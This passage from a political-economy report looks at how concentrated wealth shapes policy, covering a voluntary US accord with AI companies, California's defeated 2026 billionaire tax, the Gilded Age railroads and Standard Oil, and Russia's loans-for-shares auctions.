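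An essay in The American Prospect points out that democracies need to restrain concentrated economic power at home, yet need a great deal of economic power to compete abroad. A president who wants American companies to beat Chinese ones therefore has a motive to leave the largest of them alone. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* argues that US government support for the largest technology companies spreads their products abroad and extends their control well beyond what they own.

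The opposite reading is that the state is bringing the companies under its direction, and that a voluntary pact is a convenient way to do it. Four days before the signing, the appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's right to exclude Anthropic. The executives who signed knew that the president had ordered every agency to stop working with one of their companies. An executive order of June 2 had already led to a framework, also voluntary, for government review of frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected that this process was confidential even though it gave the government priority access to the models. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

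The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. The companies appear to have kept most of the control over how they test and audit their models, while the administration has gained access to those models and a public promise it can cite against any company that breaks it. They made this arrangement without Congress, where bills with binding rules and legal penalties were still pending. People outside the companies and the administration gained little. They can't sue over a broken promise, and they can't read the framework for reviewing models unless the White House publishes it.

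The Accord will probably constrain a company less if the government depends on it heavily. If a signatory hired a friendly auditor, officials would have to rely on contracts, procurement bans and public attacks, because the document provides no punishment. They used all of these against Anthropic when other developers were ready to take its place. They considered cancelling SpaceX's contracts but gave up the idea, so Musk has less reason than Amodei to worry about breaking the Accord.

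## California's billionaire tax and the owners who threatened to leave

In October 2025 a health-care workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, proposed that California take 5% of every billionaire's fortune. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their headquarters in the state, and their owners can move to Nevada or Florida without changing citizenship or currency, so capital mobility should be about as strong here as it ever gets. Voters rejected the tax, Proposition 40, in November 2026. By then some of the people it targeted had left the state, and they and others had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to defeat it.

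### What the tax would have taken

The measure, printed in full in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the worldwide net worth of Californians with at least $1 billion. The tax applied to the whole fortune, not just the part above $1 billion, though the rate was lower for fortunes under $1.1 billion. Someone with $100 billion would have owed $5 billion, due in 2027 or in five yearly instalments with an extra charge. Real estate, pensions and most retirement accounts were exempt. Health care would have received 90% of the money, mainly to make up for federal cuts to Medi-Cal, the state's insurance programme for people on low incomes. The rest would have gone to education and food assistance.

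The tax would have valued listed shares at their market price on December 31, 2026. For a private company, the state would have added the company's book value to 7.5 times its average yearly profit and multiplied the result by the owner's share. That formula gives a very low value for an AI developer that loses money, so the drafters barred any value below what investors had put on the company in the previous two years, unless the owner proved that the investors' price was far too high. A founder could therefore have owed a large tax on shares that were hard to sell. Founders with few listed shares could have deferred payment and given the state 5% of whatever they later took out of the company, even if they had left California by then.

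The most disputed clause concerned voting control. Many technology founders own shares with extra votes, which let them control a company while owning a small part of it. For business interests without a market price, the clause presumed that an owner's percentage of the company was at least as large as their percentage of the votes. Suppose a founder owns 5% of a private company worth $100 billion and has 30% of the votes. The stake is worth $5 billion, and the tax on it would be $250 million. Under the presumption, the stake counts as $30 billion and the tax is $1.5 billion, or 30% of the stake's actual value.

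Fox (2026), in *Proposed Billionaire Tax Exposes Dual-Share Racket*, argued that this clause could push the rate for Google co-founder Sergey Brin far above 5%. Google's parent company is listed, but the founders' ten-vote shares do not trade on an exchange, so it was unclear which rule applied to them. The Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of the measure, warned that the clause could break up founders' control. The drafters replied in an open letter, quoted in OccupySF's *The architects of California’s wealth tax idea want to clarify some things*, that nobody would pay tax on more than the market value of their holdings. The measure's text partly supports them, because an owner could replace the presumed figure with a certified appraisal. But the owner first had to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the presumed figure was substantially too high, a demanding standard with over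 a billion dollars at stake.

### A deadline in the past

The tax applied to anyone who was a California resident on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote, so by the time Californians voted, nobody could escape it by leaving. A billionaire who moved to Texas on January 2 would still have owed 5% of everything they owned at the end of the year. The drafters were addressing a problem Przeworski and Wallerstein described, that owners have the most leverage between the announcement of a reform and its enactment. In the revenue formula given earlier, the date pushed *e* close to zero for everyone who was still a resident that day.

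Billionaires who left California quickly could avoid the tax. The state received the union's first version, which appears in the California Attorney General's *2026 Billionaire Tax Act* (2025), on October 21, 2025, so they had about ten weeks' notice. That version also taxed people who had lived in California at the start of 2025 and left during the year, but reduced their bill by a quarter. The tax lawyers Noonan, Kelly and Chase (2026) explain that the union dropped this clause in a November amendment, so anyone who left by the end of December would owe nothing. The measure's text estimated that around 200 billionaires would be subject to the tax, and Noonan and colleagues thought departures could halve that number.

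Buying a house elsewhere does not by itself end California tax residency. State law treats people as residents if they are in California for more than a temporary purpose, or if their permanent home is there and they are only temporarily away. Auditors look at where someone's family lives, where they spend their time and where they run their affairs. Proposition 40 gave the tax authority ten years to challenge a return, so a billionaire who left in December 2025 might not have known until 2037 whether the move had avoided the tax.

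### Who left, and what stayed behind

Brin and his Google co-founder, Larry Page, began cutting their ties with California before the deadline, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). In January 2026, the *New York Times* reported, partly from company filings, that fifteen California companies managing Brin's investments and other interests had closed or converted into Nevada companies in the ten days before Christmas. More than 45 companies linked to Page had filed to become inactive or leave the state. Peter Thiel's investment firm announced a Miami office on December 31, and David Sacks moved to Austin. These records show that the owners were preparing to leave, but only an audit or a court could have settled whether they had stopped being residents.

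None of these moves took a major AI company out of California. Google's offices and engineers stayed in Mountain View, and the engineers kept paying California income tax on their salaries and shares. An owner's home, a company's headquarters and its legal home can move at different times. Elon Musk moved to Texas in 2020, Tesla moved its headquarters there in 2021, and it moved its legal home there from Delaware in 2024. Moving a headquarters would also do little to reduce a company's California tax, because the state taxes most companies based on their sales in the state. Brin and Page could quickly take away their own tax payments, but that is a much smaller threat than the loss of Google.

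Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) describes a deal that Meta disclosed in October 2026, in which Mark Zuckerberg promised to remain in California for eight years unless something major and unforeseen happened. In return he got non-voting shares, which he could sell to pay the tax without giving up control of Meta. The deal suggests that keeping control of the company mattered more to him than the 5% tax, and a founder can't protect that control by moving. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in January that he was perfectly fine with the tax.

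### The campaign and the vote

The main opposition committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million. Brin gave $102 million, according to *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax* (Wallace, 2026). Opponents spent $378 million in total, more than ten times what supporters spent, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). That total is nearly five times what all the AI committees spent on Congress in the same election.

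The measure's supporters estimated Brin's fortune at nearly $300 billion, so the tax would have cost him about $15 billion. His $102 million gift was worth making if it reduced the chance of paying that bill by 0.7 percentage points. Paying for the whole $378 million campaign would have cost him 2.5% of the possible tax. Olson's theory predicts that the largest member of a group will pay for a shared benefit in this situation. Other donors included the venture capitalist John Doerr and Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison. Competition between technology companies had produced a defender for Alex Bores in New York, but it did not produce a well-funded side in favour of the tax, because the rival owners shared an interest in defeating a tax on all of them.

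The opponents also funded two ballot measures of their own. Proposition 41 would have required the state auditor to review programmes funded by new special taxes before such a tax could go on the ballot, according to CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 41, which could have invalidated billionaire tax*. Proposition 42 banned new state taxes on owning financial assets, business interests and other personal property, and most retroactive taxes. If either measure had received more votes than Proposition 40, the courts could have blocked the billionaire tax even if a majority had approved it. *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* (Kiernan, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*) reports that these rival measures forced the union to spend most of its available funds on collecting signatures, which left little to answer advertisements and mailers claiming that ordinary people's retirement accounts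 would be taxed next.

The opponents had political allies as well as money. Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's main teachers' union, the California Medical Association and Planned Parenthood's state organisation all opposed the tax. Some of their objections had little to do with billionaires leaving. One was that the tax would raise only temporary revenue for continuing health care costs, and the teachers also disliked an exemption from the rules that reserve part of state revenue for schools. But the official argument against the measure began with the money California would lose when companies and rich residents left, and Newsom gave the same warning. California depends heavily on income tax from its richest residents, so officials had reason to fear their departure whether or not anyone lobbied them, which fits Lindblom's account of business power.

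A Berkeley poll in October found 45% of registered voters in favour of the tax and 43% against. By the semi-official count on November 9, 52.9% of voters (5.79 million) had voted against it and 47.1% (5.16 million) for it. The state's certified result is not due until December 11, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Results*, but the Associated Press has called all three contests. Proposition 41 failed, and Proposition 42 passed with just over 51%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*.

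Proposition 42 may matter for longer than the defeat of the tax. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) puts the money behind the measure at $159 million, mostly from billionaires, and points out that it also rules out a differently written asset tax, which some Democratic leaders might have preferred. Legislators can no longer pass a wealth tax on their own. The measure is a smaller obstacle for the union, which plans to try again in 2028, because Proposition 40 was already written as a constitutional amendment and a new version could ask voters to repeal the ban and impose the tax together. Private parties wrote a rule in their own favour and got it into the state constitution, which comes close to state capture, though a majority of voters approved it in an open election.

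### How much would the tax have raised?

The union's estimate of $100 billion is 5% of the wealth of California's billionaires, which the measure's text puts at about $2 trillion. The nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office was more cautious. In the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, it predicts that the tax would raise "tens of billions of dollars" over several years. It also predicts a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax, because some billionaires might leave.

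Economists at Stanford's Hoover Institution estimated that the tax would raise only about $30 billion, partly because nearly 30% of the tax base had already left the state. Taking 30% off the union's $2 trillion tax base lowers its revenue estimate from $100 billion to $70 billion, so early departures explain $30 billion of the $70 billion gap between the two estimates. The other $40 billion must have other causes, such as a lower estimate of what billionaires own or of how much of it the tax authority could find.

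The Hoover economists then subtracted the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay, and concluded that California would lose a net $38.9 billion. Opponents cited $25 billion in the voter guide. If the tax raises $30 billion and the state still loses $38.9 billion, the lost income tax must be worth about $69 billion in today's money.

Whether that is plausible depends on how much billionaires pay now. A paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, which one of the measure's drafters co-wrote, found that they pay about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax, or 2.4% of the total. If the state loses L dollars a year for ever, and it values future money at a discount rate r, the loss is worth

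L / r

today. If the lost payments would have grown over time, r is the discount rate minus that growth rate. The table applies the formula to three possible losses.

| Income tax lost each year | Value today if r is 3% | Value today if r is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| $1 billion, the Legislative Analyst's upper limit | $33 billion | $20 billion |
| $3.2 billion, if every billionaire left | $107 billion | $64 billion |

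At a rate of 5%, California would lose less than $69 billion in income tax even if every billionaire left permanently. At 3%, the loss would reach $69 billion if about two-thirds of their income tax disappeared. The Hoover result therefore holds only if billionaires pay much more income tax than the drafter's paper found, most of them leave for good, or their future payments keep growing quickly. Using the paper's figure and a 3% rate, a tax that raised $30 billion would break even if the state lost 28% of billionaires' income tax, and one that raised $100 billion would break even if it lost 94%.

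The voter guide made the possible loss look larger by saying that wealthy residents pay nearly half of the state's income tax. That may be true of a much larger group of high earners whom Proposition 40 did not tax. They would have had a reason to leave only if they expected the state to tax them next or their employers moved.

A second disagreement is over which departures to count. The state lost income tax from the people who left in December 2025 because the measure was proposed, and rejecting it in November 2026 could recover that money only if they came back. Those losses matter when judging whether the union should have proposed the tax, but a voter deciding how to vote should count only the departures that a yes vote would have caused. Those departures are hard to predict. The remaining billionaires would have owed the tax wherever they went, so leaving would have protected them only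 from future taxes. Opponents argued that a state that had taxed wealth once would do so again, and the union's promise of a single tax did not bind later voters. If billionaires believed the opponents, many might have left after a yes vote.

### What research finds about the rich and taxes

Most research finds that people with high incomes seldom move to avoid tax. Cristobal Young, Charles Varner and two economists at the US Treasury published the largest American study, *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite*, in 2016. They used the tax returns of everyone who reported an income of at least $1 million between 1999 and 2011. In a typical year, 2.4% of these people moved to another state, compared with 2.9% of the whole population. A 10% rise in a state's top tax rate reduced its number of millionaires by about 1%, and nearly all of that effect came from moves to Florida. Young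 and Varner argue that most people with such incomes stay because they are still working and their clients, colleagues and families are nearby.

Billionaires are less tied to one place and seem to move more. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson studied the Forbes 400, a yearly list of the richest Americans, in *Taxing Billionaires* (2023). Until 2001, a federal credit cancelled out state estate taxes, so the state where a billionaire died made no difference to the heirs. Congress then phased out the credit, which gave billionaires in states with an estate tax a reason to move to states without one. The number of Forbes 400 members in states with the tax fell by 35% relative to the other states, and older billionaires reacted most. Moretti and Wilson still found that most states would gain revenue from an estate tax, because a single billionaire's death brings in so much. California was an exception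 because its high income tax means it loses a lot of revenue each time a billionaire leaves.

People can also reduce their taxable income without moving. Joshua Rauh of the Hoover Institution and Ryan Shyu studied California's 2012 income tax increase, which raised the top rates by up to three percentage points. Only an extra 0.8% of top-bracket taxpayers left the following year, but those who stayed reported less income. Together, the two responses cost the state 45% of the expected extra revenue in the first year and 61% within two years. This supports the Hoover view that multiplying the tax rate by the existing tax base overstates revenue, though departures caused less of the loss than the drop in reported income.

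Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2024) used population records to follow rich people in Sweden and Denmark after both countries cut and then abolished their wealth taxes. They compared people who had paid the tax with slightly less wealthy people who had not, and estimated that an extra percentage point of yearly wealth tax would eventually reduce the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%. Companies shrank when their owners emigrated, but so few owners left that the effect on the whole economy was small. The response in California could be several times larger, because Californians can escape a state tax by moving to Nevada, while Swedes have to leave their country to escape a national one. In Britain, Arun Advani, David Burgherr and Andy Summers found a similarly modest rise in emigration after the government withdrew a tax privilege from long-term foreign residents in 2017.

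All of these studies count people, but California's revenue depends more on how much money leaves. Brin's fortune of nearly $300 billion is about 15% of the $2 trillion, and Page's is of similar size. The two of them are 1% of California's billionaires, yet they could account for almost all of the 30% of the tax base that Hoover says had gone. Hoover's estimate is therefore compatible with the research finding that few rich people move. With wealth this concentrated, an average from thousands of taxpayers is a poor guide to revenue that depends on the decisions of two or three people. Such dependence may become more common if AI makes a few founders much richer than other billionaires.

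### Leaving and fighting at once

Brin left California and also spent $102 million to defeat the tax. His case counts against the hopeful argument about capital mobility, that owners who can leave have no need to control the government. If he had been certain that moving would let him escape the tax, defeating it would have saved him no money. He may have doubted that the state would accept the move, wanted to be able to return, or objected to the tax on principle.

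The residence date probably made the campaign larger, as Hirschman's reasoning about owners who can't leave would predict. Billionaires who still lived in California on January 1, 2026 could avoid the tax only by defeating it, and Proposition 42's rules on retroactive taxes were aimed at that residence date. A tax that people could still avoid by moving would have raised less money, but it might have met less opposition.

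The case better fits Hirschman's darker conclusion, that the threat of leaving can work as a veto on taxes for the rich. But the threat worked through persuasion, and its effect on voters is uncertain. Nobody can separate the effect of feared departures from that of the advertisements about retirement accounts. *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026) reports that the same voters approved another tax on high incomes. An income tax gives rich people a reason to leave every year, while Proposition 40 gave those who had missed the deadline almost none. If fear of departures had decided both votes, the income tax should have been harder to pass. The threat more clearly affected Newsom and the other officials responsible for the state budget.

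Newsom himself proposes a national minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million. Moving would be a much less useful way to avoid this tax, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live and taxes many rich people on previously untaxed gains when they give up citizenship. Owners who wanted to avoid it would have to persuade Congress not to pass it.

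## Railroads, Standard Oil and the competition between states for companies, 1870 to 1914

The AI disputes of 2025 and 2026 are too recent to show how such contests end. Congress may still pass a binding law, the appeals court may rehear Anthropic's case, and Californians may vote again on a wealth tax in 2028. The American struggle over railroads and trusts lasted some forty years and ended a century ago, and it tested whether competition or capital mobility limits the power of companies. Companies could move their legal homes from state to state, and Standard Oil met new competitors before the federal government broke it up.

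### How railroads gained influence over legislatures

Railroads depended on politicians from the start, because they needed charters, land and the right to force landowners along the route to sell. Congress gave the transcontinental lines land and loans. The men who ran one of these lines, the Union Pacific, had it pay inflated prices to Crédit Mobilier, a construction company they also owned. In 1867 and 1868 Oakes Ames, a Massachusetts congressman and one of Crédit Mobilier's main shareholders, sold shares in the company to other members of Congress for much less than the shares were worth. The House censured Ames in 1873, after a newspaper exposed the scheme.

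Most railroad influence was more routine. Companies gave free passes to legislators, judges and editors, who knew that the passes might stop. Railroads also had the structural power that Lindblom later described, because a town could decline if the line went elsewhere. Towns and counties therefore borrowed money to pay railroads to come. In California, the Southern Pacific had a political department that worked to influence nominations in both main parties. The company kept much of its political influence until 1910, when Hiram Johnson won the governorship by promising to kick it out of politics.

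Railroads also had power over other businesses because they set freight rates. In *Railroad Rebates*, the journalist Ray Stannard Baker (1905) compared a freight rate to a tax. Governments had always taxed people to build roads, but Americans had let private companies build the railways and collect the money. A farmer whose town had only one line could not avoid this tax, and the railroad could secretly charge each customer a different rate.

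### What a secret rebate could do

A rebate was part of the published freight charge that a railroad paid back to a favoured shipper, usually in secret. Suppose two oil refiners have the same costs, the published charge is $1.00 a barrel, and each makes a profit of 10 cents a barrel. If one starts getting 40 cents back, its profit rises to 50 cents. It can cut its price by 20 cents and still make 30 cents, but the other refiner would lose 10 cents a barrel if it matched the new price.

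In 1872 Standard and a few other refiners tried to go further. Through a firm called the South Improvement Company, they arranged for the main oil-carrying railroads to raise their charges, give the firm's members rebates, and pay the members part of what their competitors spent on freight. Oil producers in Pennsylvania refused to sell to the members, and the state legislature cancelled the firm's charter before the plan took effect. But by then Standard had bought most of the other refineries in Cleveland, whose owners had good reason to fear the plan. Naomi Lamoreaux (2023), in *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age*, puts Standard's share of national refining capacity at about 4% in 1870. By the early 1880s Standard controlled about 90% of the country's refiners.

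Competition between railroads helped Standard get its rebates, and so helped create a monopoly in refining. A half-empty train costs nearly as much to run as a full one, so a railroad would accept a low rate from a shipper that promised heavy, steady traffic and could otherwise take it to another line. Small refiners had much less traffic to offer.

Standard then had money to spend on politics, and it gave $250,000 to William McKinley's 1896 presidential campaign. In 1908 the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst read out stolen letters that John Archbold, who ran Standard day to day, had written to Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio. Archbold had sent Foraker large payments in 1900 and, in other letters, asked for his help against bills that Standard disliked. Foraker said the money was for legal work, but the letters ended his Senate career.

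### From an Ohio court to a New Jersey charter

Standard was an Ohio corporation, and Ohio law did not let one corporation own shares in another. Merging with companies in other states was also difficult. Standard's lawyers avoided both problems by creating a trust. Shareholders of the companies Standard had acquired handed their shares to a board of trustees, which Standard's officers dominated, and received trust certificates in return. The trustees could then run dozens of legally separate companies as one business.

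The agreement stayed secret until 1888, when a committee of the New York senate made John D. Rockefeller and the heads of other trusts produce their contracts. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, read Standard Oil's contract in a published collection and sued the company. He didn't have to prove that the trust had harmed competition, because a state could cancel a corporation's charter if the company had exceeded its chartered powers. States usually won such cases.

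Ohio's supreme court ruled against Standard Oil in 1892. It could have dissolved the company but only ordered it to cut its ties with the trust, and Standard evaded the order. The trustees took years to wind up the trust, while the same men went on running its companies.

By then New Jersey had offered a safer arrangement by changing its law in 1888 and 1889 to let corporations own shares in other corporations. A holding company could now openly do what the trustees had done. In 1899 Standard made its existing New Jersey company the parent of the whole group and raised that company's capital from $10 million to $110 million. The owners, offices and refineries could stay where they were. Ohio could still act against the Ohio subsidiary, but it had no power over the parent's charter.

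### Why New Jersey sold charters, and how Delaware took over

New Jersey made a great deal of money from corporate charters for very little work. The legal scholar Charles Yablon, in *The historical race competition for corporate charters*, reports that by 1896 the governor could describe the state as "practically out of debt", and that it had no statewide taxes. By 1905 it was returning part of the school tax to local governments. In a passage printed in The Public's *Lincoln Steffens on Graft* (1905), the journalist Lincoln Steffens compared the charters to letters of marque, the licences governments once sold to privateers, and called the state's income its share of the plunder.

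The legal scholar Roberta Romano has pointed out that small states had the most to gain from this business. Charters that bring in $1 million a year pay for half the budget of a state that spends $2 million, but only 5% of the budget of one that spends $20 million. Companies can also move their legal homes extremely easily, so *e* in the revenue formula given earlier would be very high. A state that raised its fees much above its neighbours' would soon lose customers.

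Other states were soon advertising their charters. Yablon found notices for Delaware and Maine charters in a 1902 lawyers' journal, along with one for South Dakota that read "This beats New Jersey." Delaware had passed a law nearly identical to New Jersey's in 1899. According to Delaware Lawyer (2021), a lawyer named Josiah Marvel played a large part in drafting it and set up a business the same year to help companies incorporate there.

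New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson signed seven antitrust acts known as the Seven Sisters. Yablon shows that New Jersey had begun to lose its lead well before then. More companies incorporated in New York than in New Jersey in 1901, and over the next nine years New York's yearly total quadrupled and Delaware's nearly tripled, while New Jersey's fell slightly. The traditional account, which *Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* (2025) follows, instead attributes companies' move to Delaware to the 1913 acts. New Jersey's legislators were worried enough about losing fees to Delaware that they quickly backtracked on the acts. Delaware kept the business, and company taxes and fees are still among the state's most important sources of revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 corporate franchise taxes* (2026).

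Much as Lindblom described, companies could influence New Jersey's law simply by being able to leave. In *Taxing Conditions* (2015), the sociologist Alexander Jerneck compared 28 attempts to change the state's corporate law between 1830 and 1913. He concluded that politicians came to depend on corporate taxes, and that this dependence made them more likely to pass laws that suited established companies.

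### What the other states could still do

Lamoreaux argues that historians greatly exaggerated how much companies' freedom to choose where to incorporate weakened the states' power over them. In the long-held view, which Lamoreaux once shared, the states were helpless because if Ohio was strict, companies would incorporate in New Jersey, and other states would weaken their own laws to keep them. In 1903, fifteen years after New Jersey changed its law, only 13 states had made mergers easier, only about six let corporations own shares in other corporations, and 21 still limited how much a corporation could borrow. By 1915, according to Jerneck, 22 states had passed laws allowing such shareholding, but 24 had passed antitrust laws.

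The US Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that a state could set conditions for corporations from other states or exclude them altogether, so a New Jersey charter did not give a company the right to do business in Kansas. Most states came to require out-of-state corporations to obey the same rules as local ones, including the antitrust laws.

States could also tax companies chartered elsewhere. Illinois collected about $21,000 in fees of all kinds through its secretary of state in 1887 and 1888. In 1905 and 1906 it collected about $703,000 from corporations, including $90,000 from outside companies. Only 92 of the 581 outside companies that paid had New Jersey charters. Illinois had learned from the competition for charters that it could charge companies for access to its customers without being their legal home.

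Lamoreaux finds that prosecutions faded most where large companies had their biggest fixed investments. If fear of losing business had weakened enforcement, the states with the least investment to protect should have been the boldest, and states with factories that could not move should have felt safe to prosecute. New York, where many trusts had their headquarters, gave its attorney general far more money than Illinois or Kansas did but brought fewer cases. This pattern supports Hirschman's idea that owners who can't easily leave put their effort into politics. Lamoreaux thinks the strength of farmers' organisations mattered most, which is why western states kept prosecuting after eastern ones had stopped.

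Standard Oil's threat to leave Kansas did not end the state's campaign against it. In 1904 the price of crude oil fell sharply, and the state's producers blamed Standard, by far the largest buyer. Kansas began a legal and political campaign against the company, and Standard threatened to stop buying Kansas oil. The state then stepped up its lawsuits. The Illinois House voted to lend Kansas $100,000 for a public refinery, and in 1906 prosecutors from several states met in St. Louis to plan their cases together. Standard's threat also helped bring about the federal investigation that led to the company's break-up.

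The penalties varied widely. Kansas won its main case in 1911 and collected $25,000 from Standard, $500 in each of fifty counties. That was about the attorney general's yearly budget but trivial to Standard. Texas hurt the company much more, fining its affiliate Waters-Pierce over $1.6 million and expelling it from the state in 1909.

But even Texas could only remove Standard from Texas. No state outside New Jersey could make the parent company give up its shares in the other Standard companies, which was the remedy Ohio had wanted in 1892. Charter mobility therefore protected national companies from being broken up until the federal government acted, but states could still tax them, restrict them or shut them out.

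### New oil fields and new competitors

Standard's share of US refining had fallen from about 90% to roughly 64% by 1911, before the break-up could have had any effect. It fell mainly because Standard had built its position on the oil fields of Pennsylvania and Ohio and could not control the much larger fields discovered later in Texas, Oklahoma and California. After drillers struck oil at Spindletop in Texas in 1901, the companies that became Gulf and Texaco grew large enough to build their own pipelines and refineries.

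Competition seems to have weakened Standard, though slowly and only partially. Thirty years after its peak, Standard still refined more oil than all its American competitors combined. It had lost ground because geologists found oil elsewhere, which no policy could have guaranteed. Texas's repeated lawsuits also helped competition by serving local producers, who wanted to keep Standard out of the new fields. Lamoreaux thinks these suits arguably did more to shape the refining industry than the federal break-up did.

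The same may be true of farm machinery. International Harvester's share of the market for harvesting machines fell from 77% in 1911 to 67% in 1919. The company agreed to a federal settlement only in 1918, several years after Kansas, Missouri and other states had restricted or expelled it. Most of the decline came too early for the federal settlement to explain, though the timing doesn't prove that the states caused it.

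### Competing businesses and the federal laws

The businesses that Standard and the railroads had hurt were among the first to ask for regulation. Independent oil producers paid for Pennsylvania's early suit against Standard, and they pressed Congress to ban rebates in the 1870s. New York merchants wanted railroads to stop giving better rates to other ports. Farmers had more votes than either group. They had already won state laws on freight rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate rates on shipments that crossed their borders. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the following year.

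| Year | Federal measure | What it did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | Interstate Commerce Act | Banned rebates and set up a commission to oversee railroad rates | The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission could not set rates |
| 1890 | Sherman Act | Banned monopolisation and agreements that restrain trade | The Court ruled in 1895 that it did not reach the sugar trust's control of refining |
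| 1907 | Tillman Act | Banned corporate gifts to federal election campaigns | Owners could still give their own money, and no agency policed the ban |
| 1911 | Supreme Court ruling against Standard | Split the company into 34 | The same shareholders owned all of them |

Only one senator and no House members voted against the Sherman Act, which suggests that few companies saw it as a serious danger. For more than a decade it mostly wasn't one, and the largest wave of mergers in American history up to that time happened while it was in force. The Tillman Act followed a scandal in 1905, when New York investigators found that life insurance companies had secretly given policyholders' money to Republican campaigns. Its ban on company gifts to candidates survives, but companies can now give unlimited sums to super PACs.

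The break-up did little to reduce the owners' wealth. Rockefeller held about a quarter of Standard's shares and received the same fraction of each new company. Those shares soon rose in value and made him richer than before. The 34 companies did not compete vigorously at first, because they had the same owners and had inherited separate territories. But no single management could now set prices for nearly two-thirds of the industry, or offer a senator money on its behalf.

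### Did the railroads want to be regulated?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads were the most important supporters of federal regulation. They had tried to end price wars by forming pools, agreements to share traffic or revenue, but the pools kept collapsing because each member could gain by secretly undercutting the others. A federal commission might hold rates steady where the pools had failed. The railroads also preferred dealing with one federal regulator to dealing with dozens of state legislatures, as many AI developers do today. Kolko's best evidence is probably the Elkins Act of 1903, which strengthened the ban on rebates. Some railroads supported it because they were tired of paying rebates to large shippers like Standard Oil.

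Critics answer that the railroads often failed to get what they wanted. The 1887 act banned pools, although many railroad managers had hoped Congress would make them enforceable. The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the commission power to set maximum rates, and in 1911 the commission refused the railroads a general increase. Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) blames such decisions for depriving the industry of investment. Elizabeth Sanders's *Roots of Reform* (1999) traces the main federal reforms of the period to farmers and their representatives in Congress, many of whom strongly disliked the railroads.

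Kolko was right that a company's support for regulation is weak evidence of whom the rules will help. But he concluded too quickly that railroads controlled the laws Congress passed because they had wanted some kind of federal law. A company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to propose a mild version, and it may still get a harsher one.

### How far the railroad comparison holds for AI

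Ethan Zuckerman warns in *AI's railroad to corruption* (Prospect, November 2026) that AI could bring back the corrupt politics of the Gilded Age. He cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the United States will spend $10.3 trillion on AI data centres between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. Railroad building took 2.24% a year between 1870 and 1890. Zuckerman thinks economic power is likely to turn into political power, as it did in the Gilded Age, because so few companies can afford to spend this much.

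The first of these figures is partly a forecast, and spending could fall well short of it if investors lose confidence. AI chips also lose much of their value within a few years, whereas a bankrupt railroad's track usually stayed in use under new owners for decades. An AI company's political influence is therefore more fragile than a railroad's was.

Railroads also had a local monopoly that AI developers lack. A farmer beside the only line in the county had to pay its rates, but a business anywhere can send its questions to any of several nearly equal models. Data centre owners resemble the railroads more than AI developers do. If a cloud company rented scarce computers to one developer for less than it charged the others, the discount would be much like a railroad rebate. The company would have a motive to offer it if it owned part of that developer. The Hepburn Act barred railroads from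 carrying most goods they had produced themselves, to stop them favouring their own products, but American law has no similar rule for cloud companies.

In another respect, the comparison may understate the danger, because AI is becoming a main way of finding information, as Zuckerman points out. Railroads could influence newspapers, but their main product was transport.

Zuckerman credits the reforms that followed the Gilded Age, including the secret ballot and the ballot initiative, with making American politics more democratic. California adopted the initiative in 1911, under Governor Johnson, largely to end the Southern Pacific railroad's control of state politics. In 2026 billionaires used the initiative to add a ban on wealth taxes to the state constitution.

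## Russia's oligarchs, 1995 to 2005

Russia's richest businessmen made their fortunes in the 1990s, while the country was still writing its private property laws, so they could influence those laws almost from the beginning. Standard Oil, by contrast, faced courts and legislatures much older than the company. The Russian businessmen also fought one another fiercely and could move money abroad, but neither did much to protect the public.

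### How loans for shares worked

In 1995 the Russian government badly needed money. It had expected to raise about $1.9 billion that year by selling state companies, but by September it had raised only about $36 million, and parliament had banned sales of shares in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin suggested that the government borrow against the shares instead.

*"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman 2010) describes a scheme in which the Russian government auctioned the right to lend it money. Each winner received a block of shares in a state company to manage as security for the loan. If the government had not repaid by September 1996, the lender could sell the shares and keep 30% of any profit. The government never repaid, and the lenders sold the shares, usually to themselves. Shares in twelve companies changed hands this way, for loans totaling about $800 million.

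Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, both organised and won the auction for 45% of the oil company Yukos, with a loan of $159 million to the state. The state got less than $1 million more when Menatep sold the shares. In 2003 Yukos had a market value of $32.8 billion, so 45% was worth about $14.8 billion, more than ninety times what the state had received.

Several auctions were plainly rigged. The winners were often fronts for the organisers and bid just above the minimum. The Moscow Times' *Auctions End on Contentious Note* reported that three competing banks complained about the auction of the oil company Yukos, and that foreigners could not bid for Sibneft, another oil company. A third oil company, Surgutneftegaz, held its auction in the remote Siberian town of Surgut, where the airport closed for the day, and the company's own pension fund won. More than once, a disqualified bidder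 opened an envelope to show an offer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars higher than the winner's.

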